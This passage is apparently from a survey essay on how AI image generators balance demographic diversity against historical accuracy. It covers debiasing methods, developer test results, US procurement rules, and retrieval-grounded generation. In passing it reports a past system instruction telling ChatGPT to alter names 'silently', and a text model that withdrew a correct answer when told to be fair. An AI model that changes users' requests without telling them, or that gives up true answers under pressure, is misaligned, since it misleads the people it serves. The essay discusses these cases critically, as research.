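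Most of the nine generators left out many people who belonged in the images, but seldom added the wrong ones. Firefly was the exception, producing the widest range of demographic traits and the most misplaced ones. It still ranked first on the combined score, which gives missing and wrong groups equal weight, though a publisher of history textbooks would weight them differently.

With Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding "male" or "female" at random increased variety but also changed the gender of subjects like the pope. The versions that used Llama 3 avoided most of these errors, and rewriting the prompt scored best on every measure. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that generators handle "firewoman" better than "pope", because "pope" only implies the gender. Rewriting helps by specifying in the prompt that the pope is a man.

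These results show that conditional diversity can work for familiar subjects, but the test is small and fairly easy. For most of the subjects, a language model can infer the demographics from a single familiar noun. "A US senator in 1850" is harder, because the demographics depend on the role and the date together. Some of the labels are also debatable. DivBench lists "Roman legionary" among the subjects with a fixed race, although the legions recruited in North Africa and Syria as well as in Europe. A conditional system can be only as accurate as its classification of which groups had a fixed demographic makeup, and for many periods historians would hesitate to give a yes or no.

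Other recent methods apply the same correction to every prompt. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, change the numbers that the text encoder produces. They start with prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and work out which patterns in the numbers separate one group from another. They then look for a simplified version of the encoding, described by a matrix $P$, that minimises

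$$-\operatorname{Tr}(P^{\top}\Sigma P) + \lambda \lVert BP \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards keeping the overall variation between prompts, which $\Sigma$ describes, so that a firefighter remains distinct from a librarian. The second term penalises keeping the differences between groups, which $B$ describes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method then adds random variation along the group differences, because without it the people can look like a blend of groups, such as a man with feminine features.

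This calculation is the same whether or not the subject is historical. Fu and colleagues' measure of success, like FairPro's, treats an equal split between groups as ideal, so accurate pictures of the delegates of 1787 would score 0 for both gender and race. They test only occupations, for which an even split is at least a defensible aim. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), which also edits the encoded prompt, reports more variety for occupations such as carpenter and judge, and adds a score for whether the picture still shows the right occupation. That score can detect when a carpenter no longer looks like one, but not when a demographic trait conflicts with the date.

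*DebiasPI* (2025) lets the user, for example a newsroom editor, set the demographic proportions of the people DALL-E 3 depicts. The system counts the traits in the pictures so far and requests those still needed, which makes a small set match its target more closely than random choice would. But users who set their own targets have to know the history, and few people who type a prompt into a chatbot will stop to set proportions.

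### What developers have published since

In March 2025, OpenAI published a test for the kind of error that had embarrassed Google. It used prompts for groups whose members should share certain traits, such as "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person", and measured how often the people in the pictures had those traits. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o's image generation scored 97%. The same document includes tests of variety on prompts that leave race and gender open.

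| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| White people, in pictures of groups | 81% | 64% |
| Prompts for one person that gave more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
| Expected traits shown for uniform groups | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o improved on both kinds of test, which is evidence that developers don't have to give up historical accuracy to get diversity in images of present-day people. The diversity was still uneven. The share of Black people in pictures of one person rose from 0% to 19%, but the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%, and the Southeast Asian share was 0% for both models.

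DALL-E 3's 90% is also surprising because the instructions that accompanied it in 2023 called for people of varied descent. Either OpenAI had dropped that rule by the time of this test, or the rule had little effect. For GPT-4o, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would build the diversity instruction into the model instead of keeping it in text that users could extract and read.

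OpenAI said GPT-4o had saturated its test of uniform groups, meaning the test was now too easy to measure further progress. A score of 97% can still leave visible errors. If each picture independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, about 11% of users who asked for four pictures would see at least one error, compared with 28% at DALL-E 3's rate. The errors may instead be concentrated in a few prompts, so that most users would see none and some would see them constantly. OpenAI did not report the number of prompts or separate the historical prompts from those about stereotypes.

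DALL-E 3's 92% came from an easier test than DoFaiR, on which it did poorly. OpenAI chose groups with uniform traits, some of them as famous as the founders, while DoFaiR includes minor roles, mixed groups and a measure that can drop if a single face is misread. OpenAI's result applies to the clearest cases and is weak evidence about others, such as a crowd of dock workers in 1900. OpenAI also limited the test to prompts that do not state race or gender. If a user asks for a Black George Washington, OpenAI expects the model to comply, even though the picture will be historically inaccurate.

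OpenAI's later reports do not repeat these tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0, from April, and its September system card for Images 2.5 measure how often pictures that break the content policy get through, but give no figures for the variety of people or for historical groups. The new models may do better than GPT-4o, particularly when they search the web first, but the published figures do not show whether they do.

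In Balestri's test of neutral prompts, Google's and OpenAI's products both generated almost only white people. If those products still had instructions to vary race, the instructions had little effect on the prompts they were meant for. Racially diverse German soldiers may have become rarer because developers weakened the diversity instructions for all prompts, rather than because their systems learned when to apply them.

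## The dispute over fair representation and historical truth

If developers did weaken their diversity instructions for every prompt, they reduced one kind of error at the cost of bringing back narrow defaults. Whether that was a good trade depends on what a system should do when a prompt doesn't mention race or gender. Supporters of varied defaults argue as follows:

1. An open prompt has no single correct picture.
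2. A model's default repeats the skew in its training images and may amplify it.
3. Repeated skew does harm, because viewers learn from what they see.
4. The system should therefore vary the people it shows.

Critics start from different premises:

1. Users expect the picture they asked for.
2. Changes that users can't see mislead them.
3. History has facts, including facts about people's race and sex.
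4. The system should therefore not alter people unasked.

### Testing the case for varied defaults

The prompt "a doctor" has no single correct picture. "US senators in 1850" doesn't mention race or gender either, but all the senators that year were white men. Supporters can reply that a prompt counts as open only if its role, place and date leave the people's traits undecided. This narrower premise is hard to dispute, but a system needs some historical knowledge to apply it.

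The evidence on whether image models amplify skews in their training data is mixed. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) prompted SDXL 10,000 times with "a photo of a person" and compared the results with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train it. Men made up half of the faces in the collection but 65% of those SDXL produced, while the share of white people fell from 63% to 47%.

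An experiment with a simpler system shows how a model can amplify a bias in its training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose "sad" 53% of the time when the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the training labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the network reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When the labels were random apart from that bias, it classified every set as sad. The network classified faces rather than generating them, but the web captions used to train image generators are also noisy.

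Default outputs also differ too much between products to be a neutral reflection of the world. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared 400 pictures of US hospital executives from each of three generators. DALL-E showed men in 86.5% of its pictures and Google's Imagen in 50.3%. Keeping a model's defaults therefore means accepting the results of its developer's earlier choices.

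To test for harm, AlDahoul and colleagues ran four survey experiments with US residents. Some participants looked at six generated pictures, for example of chefs, and then estimated what percentage of US chefs are white. Others answered without seeing any pictures. The other experiments covered men's share of some professions and the percentages of Middle Eastern men who have beards and Middle Eastern women who wear headcovers. Varied pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments, and uniform pictures raised them in all but the one about race and professions. Telling participants that AI had made the pictures made no significant difference. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports similar effects from images in popular culture.

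The experiments show that a few pictures can shift beliefs, at least for a few minutes, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate. Six chefs of six different races are not a representative sample of American chefs, so a lower estimate could be further from the truth.

The same evidence also supports the critics. If six pictures can change what people believe about chefs, pictures of racially diverse senators from the 1800s might lead viewers to underestimate how thoroughly the Senate excluded racial minorities. However, none of these experiments tested historical pictures.

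### Testing the case against unrequested changes

Users bring expectations to a prompt. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), many participants valued diversity but expected culturally familiar or stereotypical people unless the prompt specified otherwise. This finding supports the critics' first premise but puts it in tension with their third, because the picture users find familiar can be inaccurate.

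The objection to hidden changes clearly applies to ChatGPT's old instruction to replace names "silently". Supporters can answer that defaults are hidden too, since nobody who types "a chief executive" is warned that the model nearly always shows men. Responsibility still differs, because a company knows what instructions it has written but may not know all its model's defaults. But both can mislead viewers, and disclosing either would help.

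Some critics also objected that Gemini applied its changes unevenly. The political writer Yascha Mounk reported in The Spectator that Gemini showed Chinese kings as Asian men, while the top results for "an English king" included a woman and a Black man. If that pattern was typical, Gemini preserved the historical identity of some groups but not others, perhaps because it treated "Chinese" as an ethnicity and "English" as only a nationality. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, warned in Fast Company Middle East that examples on social media might be cherry-picked, and that only a large test across many prompts could establish a bias.

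History does have facts, but that doesn't support the critics' conclusion. In Wan and colleagues' test of historical events, most of DALL-E 3's errors about race were present without any diversity instruction. Anyone who cares mainly about truth should want the system to change the people it depicts, even when the user hasn't asked, whenever its default contradicts the historical record.

### When treating groups differently is correct

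Both sides need a way to tell when a group's identity matters to the answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, studied this ability in language models and cited Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis as an example of what happens without it. They argue that fairness research has mostly treated any difference between groups as bias. Of 37 earlier fairness tests, 32 gave higher scores to models that treated all groups alike.

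They distinguish three kinds of questions. Descriptive questions have factual answers, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. Normative questions depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Correlation questions, such as how to complete "The woman worked as…", leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

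The same distinction is also useful for image prompts. "The delegates of 1787" is a descriptive request. A request for a poster encouraging girls to study physics is normative, because the poster's purpose justifies showing girls regardless of their current share of physics students. "A scientist" is a correlation request, and much of the dispute arises because each side interprets such prompts differently.

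Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets, half of them with a correct answer that distinguishes between groups and half with one that treats them alike. They used two scores:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{\text{differences correctly recognised}}{\text{questions where groups differ}}$$

$$\text{CtxtAware} = \frac{\text{differences correctly recognised}}{\text{correctly recognised differences} + \text{false differences}}$$

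A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on the first measure. A model that always singles out a group, and chooses the right one whenever the groups really differ, scores 1 on the first measure but 0.5 on the second.

Two of the ten models tested, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were better at avoiding false differences but no better at recognising real ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually made the models worse at recognising real differences, even on factual questions. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then withdrew the answer when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to report some that did not exist.

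These results come from 2024 text models, but they help explain why one standing instruction can't suit both "a doctor" and the delegates of 1787. A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), suggests that models can often recognize relevant group differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Its method, which has the model identify those differences before deciding what to do about them, worked significantly better than a single step across ten models and four tests. Friedrich and colleagues' image system likewise checks whether a subject's gender or descent is fixed before varying it.

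### Where the two arguments conflict

The arguments lead to the same conclusion when a prompt names a historical person. "George Washington crossing the Delaware" determines Washington's race and sex, so the argument for varying them by default doesn't apply. If a user asks for a Black Washington, the critics' own first premise supports providing one.

An unnamed crowd in Roman London is a harder case. The evidence doesn't fix its make-up, so supporters of intervention can vary the crowd without contradicting any record. Critics can object that viewers may take the proportions shown as a historical finding. But viewers may read an all-white crowd the same way, so not intervening doesn't avoid the problem. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić conclude that neither strict fidelity nor unrestricted diversity is enough alone. A reasonable approach is to vary the crowd within the limits of the evidence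 and describe the picture as a reconstruction.

A prompt for "a scientist" with no date doesn't specify any historical fact to get right. The conflict is between what the user expects and what many such pictures may teach viewers. Adding a date can remove most of that conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence and Portraits of 17th Century Physicists*, Rozado asked Gemini for portraits of "17th century physicists" and, after several attempts, got only one picture that somewhat resembled Newton or Galileo. Nearly all the people historians would put in that group were European men, so a diverse set of portraits misrepresents it even though the prompt names nobody.

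### How users judged diverse historical pictures

In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when an image system introduces diversity in different ways. Their 29 participants, all students at one US university, chose subjects such as World War II, Jesus or "a middle-class person". Each built a collage of ten pictures with a plain interface, then tried to improve it with three other interfaces, in varying order. All four interfaces used the same generator, FLUX.1 Schnell.

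The Diverse interface had GPT-3.5 rewrite prompts according to the leaked DALL-E 3 instructions. The Reformulative interface suggested more detailed versions of the prompt. The Agonistic interface, named after a political theory that treats conflict as a permanent part of democracy, searched Wikipedia for pages with signs of heavy dispute among editors. It then offered interpretations that challenged the usual image of the subject, each with a source and an explanation.

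| Interface | Pictures replaced, on average | Added pictures that matched what the user already intended | Diversity given as a reason for adding a picture, compared with the plain interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | n/a | 98% | n/a |
| Diverse | 1.7 | 95% | 2 points lower |
| Reformulative | 2.9 | 90% | 12 points higher |
| Agonistic | 3.1 | 67% | 19 points higher |

Automatic diversity thus usually failed to make participants choose pictures for their diversity. They gave that reason for 24% of the pictures they added with Diverse and 45% of those they added with Agonistic, according to the paper's discussion (its introduction gives 28% and 48%). They also felt less in control with Diverse than with the plain interface, and 81% rated Agonistic as more appropriate than Diverse.

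Historical inaccuracy was a common reason for rejecting pictures from Diverse. One participant said its depiction of the Chinese Communist Revolution "looked like modern people were slapped into the wrong ...". Another worried that its depiction of World War II soldiers as racially mixed would encourage misconceptions about racism.

Agonistic changed some participants' minds in ways that Diverse did not, in two cases by offering variety drawn from the historical record. One participant, who had asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, saw an interpretation based on Haiti's declaration and realised that the prompt had not specified a country. Another had hesitated to include non-white women in a collage about women's suffrage because many American suffrage leaders held racist views. An interpretation about Black women who led their own suffrage organisations changed that participant's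 mind.

But accuracy didn't guarantee acceptance. One participant rejected a picture of a Sudanese Arab, despite wanting to represent that identity, because it felt unfamiliar.

Shaw and colleagues conclude that diversity has to be authentic, meaning that it comes with relevant political context. Their results support a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that participants valued being able to choose between versions before generating pictures. The Reformulative and Agonistic interfaces both allowed this, and Diverse did not. Reformulative offered no relevant political context, yet participants rated it about as appropriate as Agonistic and felt about as much in control. The study also had no interface that simply corrected historical errors, so it can't show whether users would object to a hidden change that made a picture more accurate.

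### Asking, labelling and matching a population

One alternative is to ask the user. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that lets users specify the variety they want and check whether a set of pictures has it. Rozado also argues for customisable systems over one set of values for everybody. Letting users choose respects their intentions and makes the change visible. It works less well for historical facts, because a user who doesn't know who attended a convention can't choose the right setting. Frequent questions would also slow down simple requests.

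Showing several labelled versions requires less knowledge. For the Roman crowd, a system could offer two reconstructions with different populations and explain that both fit the evidence. For the American founders, it could label one picture as following the historical record and another as a modern recasting. Wang and colleagues recommend offering multiple options for correlation requests and cite Google Translate, which can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence with no gender. The labels matter because a user may copy one picture without its explanation.

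A system could also match the demographics of a stated population. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* reports that the physician workforce is 37% women and 5.7% Black. If a generator matched those shares and produced each picture independently, about 16% of four-picture screens would show no women and 79% would show no Black doctors. Critics might accept that as accurate, while supporters of varied defaults could fairly reply that most users would still never see a Black doctor. The choice of population is also a judgement, since US doctors, the world's doctors and doctors in 1850 differ demographically.

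### Three accounts of what went wrong

Google blamed the Gemini pictures on tuning that failed to make exceptions for groups that should not vary. In *We are the AI Problem*, the legal scholars Jacobi and Sag (2024) attribute the pictures to "overzealous efforts" to correct for unrepresentative training data. They treat both the skew and the overcorrection as more social than technological problems, with four sources: centuries of white male dominance in the historical record, present inequality, the conflict between historical accuracy and aspirational diversity, and the tendency of AI systems towards statistical averages.

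Their account explains well why developers wanted to intervene, but is weaker on why the intervention also affected images of German soldiers from 1943, since a system can vary how it depicts doctors without doing the same for those soldiers. OpenAI's later test results for GPT-4o suggest that better engineering can remove much of the conflict between fair representation and historical truth in clear cases.

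The US government gave a third account on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its first example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order says this happened because the model was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy".

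Google and the order both attribute the errors to a deliberate effort to show varied people. Google says it overlooked accuracy, while the order says accuracy was knowingly put second. Google's account fits co-founder Sergey Brin's admission of poor testing, but it comes from the company at fault. The order's account fits the pictures, in which variety did override accuracy, but the order offers no evidence that anyone at Google accepted that result in advance.

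The political reaction had begun well before the order. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in 2024 that Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had asked Google's parent company for its documents on Gemini's content moderation and diversity efforts. The magazine mocked Gemini's pictures but opposed government intervention over AI bias. In *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, Phan connects the backlash to an older culture war over diversity programmes in technology companies. That may explain why the reaction was so intense, but whether the complaint about inaccurate pictures is valid depends on the historical record.

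### The executive order and image models

The order applies to what federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI models in the private market. Agencies may buy a large language model only if it follows two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual prompts truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into outputs, unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A diversity setting that the user can see and control would therefore be easier to defend than a hidden instruction.

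The order's leading example concerns pictures, but its definition covers only models that generate "natural-language responses". This excludes a separate image generator such as Imagen 2. The definition does cover a chatbot that rewrites prompts for such a generator, and the rewritten prompt is itself a text output. A multimodal model that produces both text and pictures also seems to meet the definition, but the order doesn't specify whether the principles apply to its pictures.

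In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal procurement policy, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies buying tools for image, voice or multimodal generation must use this guidance "where practicable" to decide what documentation to request, and may choose to apply the full contract requirements. The guidance therefore covers image models, but its terms for them are weaker and more discretionary than those for language models.

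For language models, agencies must at least request the vendor's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They can also ask about system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and the order requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. National security systems are exempt, but OMB encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them too.

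Supporters can defend these rules as a limited use of the government's power as a customer, since taxpayers have reason to expect accurate tools and the rules leave private users' choices alone. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* treats the guidance mainly as a demand for disclosure. Critics can object that the order gives DEI as its only example of an ideological dogma, which is an odd way to define neutrality. OMB's restatement of the principle omits the example. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to too little scrutiny. Self-evaluation could be a serious weakness for image models, because a vendor can report good results on famous groups without testing obscure ones.

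Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the guidance as in force. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

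## Retrieving facts and reference pictures before generating

A system needs access to the historical record to follow it. Retrieval grounding looks up texts or reference pictures and gives them to the generator. Wan and colleagues' Fact-Augmented Intervention was a narrow form of this method that looked up the composition of historical groups in Wikipedia. Newer systems search the open web and also look up objects, clothing and places.

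A museum's description can establish who used an object, when, and what it was made of, while a photograph shows its proportions and colours, which few descriptions give exactly. Text can also reveal that a famous picture is wrong, which matters for a subject like Florence Nightingale's lamp.

### Florence Nightingale's lamp

Nightingale led the nurses at a British military hospital in Scutari, near Constantinople, during the Crimean War of 1854–56. According to the National Army Museum's *Florence Nightingale*, *The Times* reported that she walked among the beds at night with a light in her hand, and Longfellow's 1857 poem "Santa Filomena" helped make her famous as the lady with the lamp. Neither description identifies the kind of lamp.

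Artists often gave Florence Nightingale a spouted oil lamp, like the genie's lamp in storybooks. Landow notes in *The Lady of the Lamp* that Henrietta Rae's 1891 painting and the bronze statue in London's Waterloo Place both show an oil lamp. A spouted lamp also appeared on a £10 note that was in use from 1975 to 1994. Cook (2020) reports that almost 600 million of these notes were in circulation at their peak.

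Nightingale's lamp was a folding Turkish lantern called a fanoos, according to the Florence Nightingale Museum's *Florence the Woman*. *Throwing light on Florence Nightingale* describes this type of lantern as having a round brass or copper base that holds a candle inside a tube of waxed linen. The tube folds like a concertina around about 20 wire hoops, and a pierced metal cover with a handle and a hook sits on top.

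The evidence about the museum's own lantern is weaker. The museum describes it as "understood to have been carried by Florence", while Smithsonian magazine's *Celebrate Florence Nightingale's 200th Birthday With Exhibit Featuring Her Famed Lamp* calls it her original. Attewell (1994), then the museum's assistant curator, wrote in *Curator's Choice* that the lantern on display at the time probably never belonged to Nightingale and was only the same type as those she ordered. All three sources agree on the type, which is enough for generating a picture.

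A retrieval system could handle the prompt "Florence Nightingale with her lamp at Scutari" in nine steps:

1. It decides whether to search. The prompt names a person, a place and an object associated with her, so the generator's defaults could easily be wrong.
2. It writes queries. A text query asks what kind of lamp Nightingale carried. The picture query should wait for the answer, because "fanoos lantern" and "lady with the lamp" will tend to find different objects.
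3. It selects sources, preferring a museum that has studied the lantern to an article that mentions it in passing.
4. It extracts visual facts. "Turkish lantern" is too vague, but "a tube of waxed linen between a copper base and a pierced copper cover" describes something that a generator can draw.
5. It chooses reference pictures, such as the museum's photograph for the lantern and William Slater's 1858 photograph for Nightingale's face.
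6. It composes a prompt that specifies what to take from each picture, for instance the face from Slater's photograph but not its lack of colour.
7. The generator makes a picture from the prompt and the references.
8. A vision-language model checks the result with narrow questions about objects, such as whether the lamp has a spout.
9. If the lamp is wrong, the system changes the prompt or the reference and generates again.

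Text can also supply facts that a photograph leaves out. The Islington Education Library Service's *Copper Lamp* explains that the linen opens fully only when the lantern hangs from its handle or hook. An image of Nightingale carrying the lantern should therefore show it as a long tube, even if the reference photograph shows it collapsed.

A system that searched only for pictures could easily retrieve one with the wrong lamp. The Wellcome Collection's *Crimean War* records a popular print of Rae's painting with the lettering "The lady with the lamp (Miss Nightingale at Scutari, 1854)". This lettering matches the prompt almost word for word, whereas a photograph of the correct lantern does not show Nightingale. The catalogue describes the print as a lithograph of 1891 but gives its date as 1856, three years before Rae was born. A program that relied on the date field would wrongly date the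 print to the end of the war. Collecting more pictures might not help, because so many show the same lamp.

### Searching in rounds

*Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ORIG, a system in which a language model controls the search. The model first runs a quick search for the meaning of unfamiliar words in the prompt. It then lists the information still missing and sends each question to Google's text or image search. It keeps a text only if it fits the prompt and agrees with the material collected so far, and it filters the pictures in a similar way. After each round, it decides whether to search again. Finally, it extracts the useful visual details, removes duplicate pictures and writes a longer prompt that directs the generator to the relevant parts of the references.

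The agreement rule filters out irrelevant results, but it could also remove correct ones for a subject like Nightingale. If the first results showed spouted lamps, ORIG might reject the museum's correct description as inconsistent.

Tian and colleagues tested ORIG on FIG-Eval, a set of 514 prompts in ten classes with 4,093 true-or-false questions about the pictures. They had discarded prompts that existing models could draw correctly without a search, which partly explains the low starting scores. The classes closest to history are Culture and Events, although the paper treats Events as a fast-changing class, which suggests that many of the events are recent. The table shows the percentage of questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got right.

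| What the generator received | Culture | Events | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.5 | 30.4 | 34.6 |
| Prompt expanded from a language model's memory | 50.7 | 38.1 | 41.4 |
| Results of picture search | 46.9 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
| Results of text search | 47.7 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Results of both searches | 50.5 | 49.4 | 51.4 |
| Correct references chosen by people | 85.4 | 82.5 | 81.8 |

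For Events, searching did 11 points better than relying on the language model's memory, and text search alone provided most of that gain. For Culture, searching added nothing with Gemini, but it helped the two other generators, by 4 points for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 11 for the open model Qwen-Image.

The last row shows how much better searching could improve the results. ORIG found about 75% of the facts it needed, but its pictures were right on only 51% of the questions. The generator also limits accuracy, since it still got about 18% wrong when given correct references.

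More searching did not close the gap. When Tian and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three instead of two, the share of facts found rose from 75.0% to 75.1%, and the accuracy of the generated pictures fell from 51.4% to 50.9%. They suggest that the extra text described details too minor for the generator to draw and that the extra reference pictures brought in irrelevant objects. The half-point drop could be chance, but the third round clearly brought no benefit.

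The scores depend on GPT-5, which both ran the searches and graded the pictures. Its average scores for the ten classes correlated closely with people's scores (0.93), but its individual verdicts could still be unreliable. The correct answer to every question was "true", so a grader that tends to answer "true" would inflate all the scores. The benefit of searching is better supported than the exact percentages. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL ran the searches and GPT-5 only graded, searching still added about seven or eight points over memory for all three generators.

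ORIG searches before it generates anything, whereas *World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes a picture first. It uses GPT-4o to score that picture for its match to the prompt, coverage of the prompt's key words and visual appeal. A coordinating program then chooses whether to reword the prompt, fetch reference pictures or do both. The system runs up to two rounds by default, stops early if the score is high enough, and otherwise returns the best picture.

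Son and colleagues tested World-To-Image on 100 prompts about memes, recent news, popular culture, celebrities and niche concepts. A language model's rating of accuracy to the prompt rose from 75.5 for the generator OmniGen2 alone to 86.8 with World-To-Image. The rating was only 79.0 when an earlier method reworded the prompts. This suggests that the reference pictures helped, although some of the gain may come from having several attempts.

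The test had no history category, and the design is weak on historical subjects. A picture of Nightingale with a spouted lamp matches every key word in the prompt, so it could score well on the first attempt and never trigger a search.

### Training a model to search

ORIG and World-To-Image give instructions to existing language models. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-Searcher*, instead trained a small vision-language model to do the searching and left the image generator unchanged. The search model can look for text or pictures, and can open a web page to get a summary.

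The search model was trained first on 10,000 examples of searches by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then by trial and error on 6,000 more prompts. In the second stage, half of the reward depended on whether the final prompt contained enough correct information and half on the finished picture. Rewarding only the picture would have been unreliable, because Qwen-Image sometimes produced a poor picture from correct information.

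Feng and colleagues also made KnowGen, a test of 630 prompts that people had checked. Its subjects include history, religion, politics, culture and architecture, along with physics, films and games. Each picture receives a weighted score:

$$K = 0.1F + 0.4V + 0.4T + 0.1A$$

$F$ is faithfulness to the scene in the prompt, $V$ is the accuracy of visual details, $T$ is the accuracy of any required text, and $A$ is visual appeal. The formula gives most of the weight to facts, so an attractive picture with the wrong uniform and a misspelled banner scores badly.

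Gen-Searcher raised Qwen-Image's score from 15.0 to 31.5 out of 100. Without the training, the same vision-language model reached 22.9 by following written search instructions, so searching accounts for about half of the gain and training for the rest. Gen-Searcher also raised the scores of generators it had not trained with, from 31.0 to 47.3 for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and from 50.4 to 53.3 for Google's Nano Banana Pro.

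KnowGen has no separate score for history. The closest figures cover a group of subjects that includes history, culture, science, medicine and sport. For that group, the score for visual details rose from 6.8 to 26.9 with Qwen-Image and from 39.5 to 45.1 with Nano Banana Pro. Even the best combination therefore received less than half of the available points.

The test is also partly circular. Nano Banana Pro made the reference pictures that KnowGen treats as correct, from prompts that Gemini 3 Pro had researched, so a picture could gain points by repeating an error in the reference. Human checks should have removed obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who knew Nightingale only from paintings might have accepted the spouted lamp.

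GPT-4.1 scored the pictures in both training and testing, so Gen-Searcher may partly have learned how to get high scores from GPT-4.1. There is some evidence against this explanation from WISE, an easier test of world knowledge by another research group, where Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77 out of 1 with Gen-Searcher.

### When searching makes pictures worse

Reference pictures can make images worse when the prompt requires no outside facts. *AR-RAG* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several older retrieval methods with generators that did not use retrieval. One of its tests, GenEval, measures composition, such as whether a picture contains "a green couch and an orange umbrella".

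On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrieval method ImageRAG scored 0.24, while SDXL, its counterpart without retrieval, scored 0.55. On prompts with two objects, ImageRAG scored 0.06 and SDXL scored 0.74. Another method, RA-CM3, lowered the score of the generator Janus-Pro from 0.71 to 0.65. A third, RDM, scored 0.36, about the same as a comparable generator without retrieval, which scored 0.37.

ImageRAG's failures came from following the reference image too closely. Given a photograph of an apple on a tree, it copied the branches as well as the apple. For a prompt about a green cup and a yellow bowl, it retrieved a picture of a Starbucks cup and reproduced the pattern. It also left out objects that were missing from the reference, such as the umbrella in a prompt that also mentioned a couch. In a historical scene, it could similarly copy a lantern from a museum photograph and leave out the hospital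 that the prompt asked for.

GenEval measures the possible harm from retrieval better than the possible benefit, because it tests common objects, such as couches, that don't require retrieval. The result for RA-CM3 also comes from a reconstruction by Qi and colleagues, since the original model was not public.

The paper's own method retrieves small patches instead of whole pictures. At each step, it searches for patches whose surroundings resemble the part of the image already drawn. The better of its two versions raised Janus-Pro's score to 0.78. This can help objects fit together, but it does not check facts, so it could make the wrong lamp more convincing.

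Wang, Feng and colleagues trained a model to decide when to search in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (July 2026). They began with 20,840 prompts from a commercial image platform and identified twelve kinds of knowledge that generators often lacked. One is "Factual & Historical", with the example of Spartan soldiers at Thermopylae in accurate bronze armour.

Their test contains 651 prompts that need outside knowledge and 100 that do not. The table shows scores out of 100 for the generator Qwen-Image-2. "Blind" search looks up every possible gap a language model flags, while "selective" search looks up only those that seem likely to affect the picture.

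| What the prompts need | No search | Blind search | Selective search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Mainly reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Mainly facts from text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Blind search improved results when the generator lacked the relevant knowledge and worsened them otherwise. The selective column slightly overstates the benefit of selective search, because that procedure made pictures with and without the search results and kept the better one. Keeping the better picture probably explains much of the improvement on prompts that needed no search.

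The trained system works in three stages, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a prompt for a Chinese celebrity working in a field in the 1970s. First, the model lists gaps the generator may have in its knowledge, rates how serious each one is, and searches only for information to fill the important ones. Here, it looks up the celebrity's face, farm work on a rural commune, photographs from the decade and a long-handled hoe. It then selects references for the scene, the clothes and the face. Finally, it writes a prompt that describes the hoe's curved iron blade and excludes modern objects. The model skips the search when the prompt is for a porcelain teapot on a marble table.

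Wang and colleagues define searching for a fact as unnecessary for a particular generator if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{with search}} - Q_{\text{without search}}\right] < \epsilon$$

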